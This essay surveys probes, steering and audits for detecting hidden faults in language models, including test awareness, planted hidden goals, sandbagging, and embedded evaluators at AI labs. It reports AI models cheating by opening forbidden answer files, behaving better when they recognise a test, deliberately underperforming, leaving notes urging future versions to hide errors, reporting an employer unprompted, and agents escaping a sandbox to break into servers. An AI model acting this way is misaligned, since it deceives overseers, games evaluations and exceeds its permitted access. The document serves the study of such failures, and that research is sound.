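A probe and a judge can both detect a user's request for help with a fake invoice, and the probe's only advantage is that it costs less. Probes would be much more valuable if they also caught problems that a careful reader of the text could not. *Rogue AI Agents* describes features, such as those for password changes and account permissions, that become active before an agent makes a risky tool call. It also notes that probes may partly pick up evidence already in the text, and that nobody knows whether they catch failures that current monitors miss.

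The best evidence on this comes from Liars' Bench, a collection of 72,863 lies and honest answers from four open-weight models. Liars' Bench tested several lie detectors, including ones that use activations, and found that they often failed when the conversation alone didn't show whether the model was lying. Internal methods should have an advantage in those cases. For now, the evidence that probes are inexpensive to run as monitors is much stronger than the evidence that they find hidden problems.

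### Detecting invented facts

Language models sometimes make up names, dates and citations. Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) trained probes to flag the made-up ones word by word as the model writes. To get labels, they had a language model with web search check each name, date and citation in long answers and mark the ones it found to be made up. They trained the probes to predict these labels from the activations at those words.

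The researchers' best classifier reached an AUROC of 0.90 on Llama 3.3 70B. Semantic entropy, which must sample several answers to the same question and measure how much their meanings differ, reached 0.71. The probes also detected wrong answers to mathematics problems, although the researchers had trained them only on invented names, dates and citations. The web searches made labelling expensive, but labelled answers from one model also worked for training probes on others. The team published its data, so anyone training a probe for a new open-weight model can avoid most of that cost.

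Such a probe can change how an evaluator interprets a benchmark score. If a model answers 60 of 100 factual questions correctly, but the probe flags 15 of those answers, some of the 15 may be lucky guesses that the model would get wrong on another run. The probe gives the evaluator a second measure besides the model's own confidence rating, which rarely separated successes from failures well in the Princeton tests of agents. Web search is still the better check on any single claim. A probe will probably miss false statements that the model learned from its training data, because the model may process them the same way as true ones.

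The Cognitive Revolution's *Don't Fight Backprop*, an interview with two of Goodfire's researchers, describes how the company also used a probe for invented facts to reward the model during training for answers with fewer of them. Goodfire reported that Gemma 3 12B then made up facts 58% less often, with the probe still running alongside it. Goodfire's researchers take seriously the worry that the model could learn to score well on the probe without becoming more truthful. An evaluator should therefore check such a model by other means, such as web search, rather than with the probe used to train it.

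Goodfire has since used probes to penalise cheating. *Scientists Have Found a New Way to Control AI's Behavior* (Booth, 2026) describes an experiment in which models received mathematics puzzles and a file of answers that they were told not to open. With ordinary training, they learned to open it almost every time. A benchmark that marks only the final answer would have given them nearly full marks. A probe for cheating would give reason to doubt that score, but so would a log of the files each model opened. The probe is more useful for shortcuts that leave no such record. Goodfire has tested its method only on models about 1/300th the size of the leading ones.

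### Models that recognise a test

A model may behave better when it can tell that it is in a test. *The Promise of White-Box Tools for Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, by FAR.AI, describes the worst case, in which a model becomes deceptive, its developer misses this because the model also behaves deceptively in tests, and the developer releases it. But even a model with no plan to deceive anyone can get a misleading test score if it responds differently to text that looks like a test.

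Suppose a model recognises a share r of the items in a test. It breaks a rule on a share a of the items it recognises and a share b of the others. The benchmark then measures

ra + (1 − r)b.

If the model recognises 80% of the test items (r = 0.8), and the rate is 1% on those items (a) and 6% on the rest (b), the measured rate is 2%. If the model treats real requests like the items it didn't recognise, the rate in use will be 6%, three times the measured rate. Adding more questions of the same kind would make the 2% estimate more precise but wouldn't bring it closer to 6%.

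A model that recognises a test doesn't always change its behaviour. It has little reason to answer a question about the Earth's core differently in a test, so a and b may be equal for such questions. Large differences are more likely in tests of safety and honesty. But any benchmark score rests on the assumption that the model would have behaved the same way outside the test, and the answers alone can't confirm this.

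The simplest way to find out whether a model can recognize a test is to ask it. Needham and colleagues (2025) showed models 1,000 prompts and conversations from 61 datasets and asked whether each one came from a test. Gemini 2.5 Pro did well, with an AUROC of 0.83, but people did better, at 0.92. Because the question itself suggests that the prompt might be a test, the result doesn't show that the model considers this during an ordinary benchmark. Evaluators can also search a model's written reasoning for remarks about being tested, but Booth explains that models can be selective about what they write when they suspect someone is watching.

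Probes avoid the leading question because they work on ordinary runs. Nguyen and colleagues (2025) trained probes on Llama 3.3 70B to tell test prompts from real ones. The probes also correctly classified existing safety tests as tests, which suggests that those tests look artificial to the model. Chaudhary and colleagues (2025) ran a similar experiment on 15 open-weight models with 0.27 to 70 billion parameters and found that the signal grew steadily stronger with model size. Neither result proves that the models treat tests differently, because test questions have a distinctive style and a larger model may simply represent style more precisely.

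Researchers have to change a model's awareness of being tested to find out whether that awareness affects its behaviour. Abdelnabi and Salem (2025) found a direction for test awareness in several open-weight reasoning models, then steered the models towards and away from it. This changed how often the models complied with harmful requests and repeated stereotypes. Steering away from test awareness made some models safer and others less safe, and the size of the effect also varied. Evaluators therefore have to measure the effect on each model and can't correct published scores by a standard amount.

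Hua and colleagues (2025) checked whether steering works on a model they had trained to behave differently in tests, so they knew how it would behave in ordinary use. The model learned to add type hints, which are optional notes in Python code, more often in tests. They also taught it that a particular cue always meant a test. Steering made the model write code as it would in ordinary use, even when the cue was present. They built the steering vector from the model before this training, so they didn't need examples of the behaviour. But the behaviour was harmless and artificial, and a model that learned to recognise tests by itself may represent them differently.

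Access to internals has its clearest advantage in checking whether a model behaves differently because it recognizes a test. Without that access, an evaluator can make the test more realistic and see whether the answers change, but if the answers stay the same, the new version may still not have been realistic enough. With the weights, the evaluator can keep the question fixed and change only the model's internal signal for being in a test. As with any steering, they should compare the effect with that of a random vector and check that the model still does ordinary tasks well.

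### Looking for a planted behaviour

In an auditing exercise, one group trains a model to have a hidden fault and another group tries to find it. The organisers know what the fault is, so they can measure how often auditors find it.

In 2025, Marks and colleagues at Anthropic ran the best-known exercise. They trained a model to seek high scores from the scoring system used in its training, even where that system was mistaken. For example, the model would add chocolate to recipes where it didn't belong because it had learned that the scoring system rated such recipes higher. Four teams then had three days to find out what was wrong. Three could inspect the weights and the training data, and all three found the hidden goal. The fourth could only send the model questions and did not find it.

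This is weak evidence for interpretability. If access made no difference and one of the four teams was bound to fail, there was a one-in-four chance that it would be the team without access. The successful teams also had the training data, so the comparison can't separate the value of reading activations from the value of reading documents. They used sparse autoencoders, but also searched the data and questioned the model. Other researchers have since released a version based on Llama 3.3 70B, which anyone can use to repeat the exercise with more teams and different kinds of access.

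AuditBench (Sheshadri and colleagues, 2026) makes such comparisons on a larger scale. It contains 56 models, each with one of 14 planted behaviours, such as flattering users or secretly favouring a particular country. The models don't admit to the behaviour when asked. An AI agent investigates each model with a chosen set of tools, so researchers can compare success rates between tools. The agent did best with tools that need no access to a model's internals, especially those that had other language models write many varied prompts for the model under study. Interpretability tools sometimes helped, but several that had worked well when tested on their own gave the agent little help.

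Internals were much more useful in a 2025 study of models given a little extra training on a narrow subject. The researchers ran the original and retrained models on the same random text and subtracted one model's activations from the other's. When they added this difference to the retrained model's activations as it wrote, it produced text similar to the extra training data. An AI agent that could see these results was more than twice as good at identifying the general purpose of the training as agents that could only ask questions, and over 30 times better at finding specific details. The study covered Gemma, Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. The method needs both versions of the model, which outsiders often have when someone retrains an open-weight model.

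The UK AI Security Institute ran a test closer to benchmarking in December 2025. One team trained some models to underperform on purpose, and another tried to distinguish them from models that were actually weak. The second team couldn't do this reliably from the models' outputs. Probes looked more promising but were also unreliable. Further training worked best, and a single correct demonstration was enough to restore the hidden ability. However, training sometimes also improved models that weren't holding back, so a higher score doesn't prove that a model was underperforming on purpose. The method requires access to the weights or a paid service for further training, but it doesn't require reading activations.

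### Whether planted faults are too easy to find

Critics of these exercises object that planted behaviours are easier to find than natural ones. Auditors know there is something to look for, and organisers usually plant it with brief training on one subject. The researchers who compared activations before and after training suspect that their method works so well because such narrow training leaves an unusually strong trace. AuditBench also found that behaviours planted by training on documents describing them were easier to find than those planted by training on examples of the behaviour.

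There are fewer studies of natural faults, and they don't consistently favour internal methods. Xiao and Aranguri used activations to find the fault in Olmo 2. *Why Did My Model Do That* investigated a behaviour in Kimi K2.5 without using activations. In a simulated office where it came across a document about surveillance, the model reported its employer 65% of the time. When the researchers replaced the document's contents with something mundane, the rate fell to 0%. DeepSeek V3.2 never reported anyone in the same setting. Changing one document was enough to identify the trigger, and anyone could run the same test on a closed model.

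Anthropic used its natural language autoencoders, which describe activations in sentences, to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before releasing it. The audit looked for naturally occurring faults in a leading model, but outsiders can't repeat it, and nobody can calculate its success rate because there is no list of the model's real faults.

The objection affects how much reassurance a clean audit can give. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a model has a serious hidden fault, and auditors who find 75% of planted faults find nothing. If they find natural faults equally often, the chance of a fault falls to 0.2 × 0.25/(0.2 × 0.25 + 0.8), or about 6%. If they find only 30% of natural faults, it falls only to about 15%. An auditor could estimate the success rate for natural faults by checking old versions of open models, such as Olmo 2, whose faults others have since discovered, provided the people searching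 haven't read about those faults.

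## What checks on open models can say about closed ones

Outsiders can't probe or steer the activations of GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5.5, because OpenAI and Anthropic don't release the weights. Most of what researchers know about how language models work internally comes from open models with 70 billion parameters or fewer. Whether those findings apply to the closed models that most people use depends on how similar the models are.

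### The argument for transfer

Researchers who generalise from open models to closed ones rely on three premises:

1. Closed models have roughly the same architecture as open ones.
2. Their developers train them in roughly the same way.
3. Models with a similar architecture and similar training develop similar internal structure.

If all three are true, a mechanism that exists in Gemma or Olmo probably exists in Claude as well.

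Anthropic's circuit tracing is good evidence for the first premise. The method assumes a model made of attention and feed-forward layers, and it worked on Claude 3.5 Haiku as well as on Gemma 2 2B and GPT-2. Outsiders can't check the details, though. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, has had staff inside Anthropic since October 2026, and even they may not see the models' architecture, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. Open models are also becoming less alike, as some now mix attention with recurrent layers. Barez and colleagues list transferring methods beyond transformers among the field's open problems.

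Open and closed models go through similar broad stages of training, but their training data is much less alike. Olmo 2's tendency to comply with some harmful requests came largely from its preference data, so there is no reason to expect it in Claude unless Anthropic's data contains similar pairs. Even open models can behave very differently from one another. Given the same document about surveillance, Kimi K2.5 often reported its employer and DeepSeek V3.2 never did, so neither would be a good guide to what a closed model would do.

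Some faults have also appeared first in closed models. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that during training, GPT-5.6 Sol began leaving instructions advising future versions of itself to hide errors from users. A researcher could look for this behavior in Olmo's checkpoints, but if it isn't there, studying Olmo can't help explain it.

For the third premise, the best-known example is the induction head, an attention head that continues repeated patterns. If a text mentions "Harriet Vane" and later "Harriet" again, the head attends to the word that followed the first "Harriet" and makes "Vane" more likely. In 2022, Catherine Olsson and colleagues at Anthropic found signs of such heads in models of many sizes. They had strong causal evidence only for small models made entirely of attention layers, and their evidence for larger models was mostly correlational.

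Individual neurons recur across models much less often. In 2024, a team led by Wes Gurnee compared copies of GPT-2 that differed only in their random starting weights, and found that just 1–5% of neurons responded consistently to the same inputs across the copies. This probably understates the similarity, because models spread most concepts over many neurons. Whole steps of reasoning seem to recur more reliably. When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, Gemma 2 2B and Claude 3.5 Haiku both reach "Austin" partly through an intermediate step that represents Texas.

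Other findings change with model size. The internal signal that a model is being tested was stronger in larger models, and so was the fault in Olmo 2. Finding no problem in a small open model could therefore give false reassurance about a large closed one.

In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) ran the same lie-detection experiment on four open models. They trained a probe for each model on transcripts from Liars' Bench in which the model either answered truthfully or followed an instruction to lie. With only the text of the reply, the probe reached an AUROC of 0.91 on Gemma 27B and 0.78 on Mistral 24B. Adding token probabilities and activations raised both to 0.99. Because the gain was smaller for Gemma than for Mistral, a test on just one of them would be a poor guide to how much internals add for a closed model, which could resemble either.

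Testing a few more open models adds only limited evidence about closed ones. If only half of all model families had some property, four families chosen at random would still all have it about 6% of the time (0.5⁴). In practice, researchers pick models that are popular and small enough to run, so the sample isn't random.

The evidence justifies trying a method on a closed model after it has worked on several open ones, but it is much too weak to support assuming that the closed model has the same fault or error rate.

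### What outsiders can check through a service

Querying a model through a service is often enough to answer questions about averages. In another experiment, Goyal and colleagues trained 1,650 small classifiers and estimated how far each one's average prediction differed between two groups of people. With a large enough probe, more queries cut the error by 0.04 to 0.10, while access to internals cut it by only 0.01 to 0.03. The auditor mainly needed more outputs, because the difference could be estimated from them. The same reasoning applies to a benchmark score. Outsiders can also repeat the questions, reword them and change the surrounding documents, whoever owns the model.

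Rare failures are much harder to measure this way. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent tests is (1 − p)ⁿ. This chance is 5% when p ≈ 3/n, so 1,000 tests without a failure can't rule out a failure rate of 0.3%. At that rate, a service that handles a million requests a day would produce 3,000 failures daily. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) warns that query limits can prevent evaluators from getting statistically significant results, and that a service's safeguards can hide what the underlying model can do.

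Outsiders also have to trust that the service returns the model's real answer. Using tiny artificial classifiers, Goyal and colleagues simulated a developer who answers a query with the model's response to a different input, chosen to look plausible. A detector given only the final predictions did no better than guessing, however many queries it had. It did better when it was also given the classifier's raw scores and hidden layers. A swapped answer from a language model would often be easier to notice, but a developer trying to deceive auditors could swap answers more subtly.

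### How much access an audit needs

Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, argue that auditors need much more than a service. They distinguish these kinds of access:

| Access | What the auditor gets | Checks it makes possible |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Answers to chosen inputs | Benchmarks and hand-written attacks |
| Grey-box | Some internal information, such as token probabilities | Attacks that use those probabilities |
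| De facto white-box | Permission to run any analysis, without copying the weights | Probes, patching, steering and further training |
| White-box | The weights themselves | The same checks, on the auditor's own machine |
| Outside-the-box | Training data, code, documents and internal test results | Tracing faults to the data or to the developer's decisions |

Other researchers use these terms differently. In *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026), a company with grey-box access can see the logs and prompts of a system it deploys but not the model's internals. Because definitions vary, readers of an audit need to know exactly what the auditor could do.

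Casper and colleagues point out that auditors can try only a tiny share of possible inputs, so they test the ones they think of and miss hidden triggers and unusual attacks. Auditors also can't test the parts of a service separately. Suppose a service refuses 99 of 100 harmful requests. The model may have refused all 99, or a filter may have blocked them before they reached a model that would have answered 40. Both systems get the same score, but the second is much less safe if someone gets past the filter. A developer who knows the test can also correct the model's answers to it without fixing the underlying fault.

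The evidence since then is stronger for access to training data and further training than for reading activations, which helped only sometimes in AuditBench and was unreliable in the UK AI Security Institute's test.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats black-box access as the minimum for an informative audit and leaves open when auditors need more. It correctly notes that the same black-box test works on any architecture and lets the company reveal less about its model. Its claim that the results are certain to match how the system behaves in practice is too strong, because a model may behave differently when it recognises a test.

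Goyal and colleagues studied how far more data can make up for an auditor's limited access. Averaged over their four language models, a probe with 3,000 transcripts and no activations reached an AUROC of 0.90, slightly below the 0.92 of a probe with 100 transcripts and activations from one layer. With 3,000 transcripts and one layer, it reached 0.98. Nearly all the benefit came from the layer closest to the output, and each additional layer added 0.01 or less. An auditor who can't get the weights might therefore ask for only that layer's activations.

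The experiment probably exaggerates the value of activations. The text-only probe received a compressed count of the words in each transcript, whereas a real auditor could have a language model read the transcript itself. The activations may also have carried traces of the instruction to lie, which a probe could detect without recognising the lie. With full access and the most data, the average AUROC fell from 0.99 to 0.67 on kinds of lie that weren't in the training examples. The probes for Llama and Mistral did no better than chance on one of these, in which a model facing a harmful request chooses a different answer from its usual one.

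At the start of 2026, few outsiders could choose how much access they had to closed models. In January, *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) described access to internals, source code and training data as "currently highly limited". In June, *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) observed that competition was making companies more secretive.

### Evaluators inside OpenAI and Anthropic

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face's servers while trying to cheat on a cybersecurity benchmark. Goyal and colleagues recount that three researchers carried out the only outside investigation at OpenAI, working in the company's offices for six days. The researchers had to keep to seven questions agreed in advance and could not query the main model involved. OpenAI could redact any non-public information from their report. California's reporting law did not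 apply because it covers only certain incidents involving death, injury or catastrophic risk.

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught this problem, which arose much earlier in development. In September, Anthropic pledged to let independent evaluators work inside the company with access similar to an employee's. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to do the same.

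Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that METR had started. NDTV reports that six METR employees have office space, company computers and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, except to customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture. Anthropic can require narrow redactions but can't veto METR's findings, and METR may question the redactions in public. Other evaluators have weaker rights. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit that is reviewing one chapter of a risk report, needs Anthropic's approval to publish.

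The first evaluator Anthropic named was Accenture, a consulting company. Anthropic pays for this work directly, and the two companies already run a joint business group, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that nobody who has other significant business with an AI company should assess it.

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed on 16 November with four organisations. Their terms come from the evaluators' own announcements and from OpenAI's text, which Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes at length:

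| Evaluator | What it will examine | What it may publish |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether selected models try to subvert their developers' control, over four months | Two reports, from which OpenAI may redact confidential evidence |
| Goodfire | Model internals during training runs | Some findings, though OpenAI's researchers are the main audience |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Findings, after OpenAI's redactions |
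| Transluce | OpenAI's own alignment tests, over six weeks from early December | Results on released models only |

Transluce, a non-profit research lab, writes in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. Apollo may talk only to employees whom OpenAI has approved. It can publish what they say only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, complained that none of the four can read OpenAI's internal messages, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI answered that no standards for such work exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

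Mowshowitz welcomes the programme but concludes that it falls short of Altman's promise. The terms support that conclusion, since an ordinary employee doesn't need permission to talk to a colleague.

These arrangements could still provide the missing evidence that findings on open models hold for closed ones. Goodfire developed many of its methods on open models and will now use them inside OpenAI. If it published results from the same test on Olmo and on one of OpenAI's models, outsiders could compare them directly, although they could repeat only the Olmo test. Transluce's pilot runs into January 2027, so its report won't appear before then.

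### The dispute over open weights

Publishing the weights avoids all these negotiations, but the developer can't take the weights back, and users can remove the model's safeguards. Critics think these drawbacks outweigh the benefit of more scrutiny.

In July 2026, an open letter urged American policymakers not to prohibit open weights. Its signatories grew from just over 20, including IBM, to more than 70, with Google, Microsoft and Nvidia among them, according to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*. The companies acknowledged "real and distinct risks" but argued that open models let more people find and fix faults, and that defenders need models as capable as the ones attackers use. Days later, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, disputed that open weights make safeguards easier to develop and thought the opposite at least as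 likely. Both sides have a financial interest, since Nvidia sells the chips that run open models and Anthropic sells a closed one.

Hugging Face's own investigation of the July attack supports the argument about defenders. Its staff wanted to reverse-engineer what the agents had done, but the safeguards on Claude Opus and Fable wrongly flagged the work as an attack and blocked it, so the staff used open-weight models instead. The developer of a closed model could reduce this problem by giving verified defenders a less restricted version, but the victim of an attack would then need the company's approval before starting work. The case shows that open models are useful as tools, apart from anything researchers learn by studying them.

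The research on internals is a weaker argument for releasing the strongest models, because most of it used much smaller ones. It supports releasing more small models with their training data, since small models have less potential for misuse. But some findings change with model size, and researchers need access to larger models to study those changes. De facto white-box access would let them examine a larger model's internals without getting a copy of its weights. So far, OpenAI and Anthropic have offered anything like it only to evaluators they choose.

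### Who pays for open research and who owns its tools

The open work depends on companies that release models, on grants, and on volunteers who maintain programs such as TransformerLens. If Google stopped publishing dictionaries for Gemma, few university groups could afford to replace them. Independent auditors of closed models also need outside money. METR raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026. Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI, though OpenAI covers its computing costs.

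The largest change of ownership is at Hugging Face, where most open models can be downloaded. In September 2026, Nvidia confirmed that it was buying the company for $12.93 billion, about 86 times its revenue (Stanciuc, 2026, *Nvidia confirms it is buying Hugging Face for $12.93bn*). Investors would receive about $11.9 billion and employees who stay would receive up to $1 billion, according to Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Edges Down On DOJ Interest*. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has promised that the site will stay open to other companies' models and clouds, and that nobody will need Nvidia chips to use it.

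Nvidia expects to complete its purchase of Hugging Face in the first half of 2027. The US Department of Justice has asked whether the deal would let Nvidia capture a fundamental distribution point for AI, according to NDTV's *Exclusive-US DOJ is inquiring about Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face, sources say*, but the questions may not lead to any action. When Nvidia bought SchedMD, which makes open software for running supercomputers, in December 2025, specialists worried about losing access, and Nvidia made a similar promise of continued support.

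Anyone who has already downloaded a model could keep testing it whatever Nvidia decided. But a new owner could make it harder to find models, compare their scores or repeat a published experiment, because many papers and tools link to files on the site. Researchers can limit this risk by storing copies of the exact weights and data they used somewhere else.

The purchase could also affect audits of closed models. Hugging Face is in early talks to become one of Anthropic's evaluators, and Anthropic says that evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they assess. Nvidia backs both Anthropic and OpenAI, so Hugging Face would have trouble meeting the spirit of that rule once Nvidia owned it.
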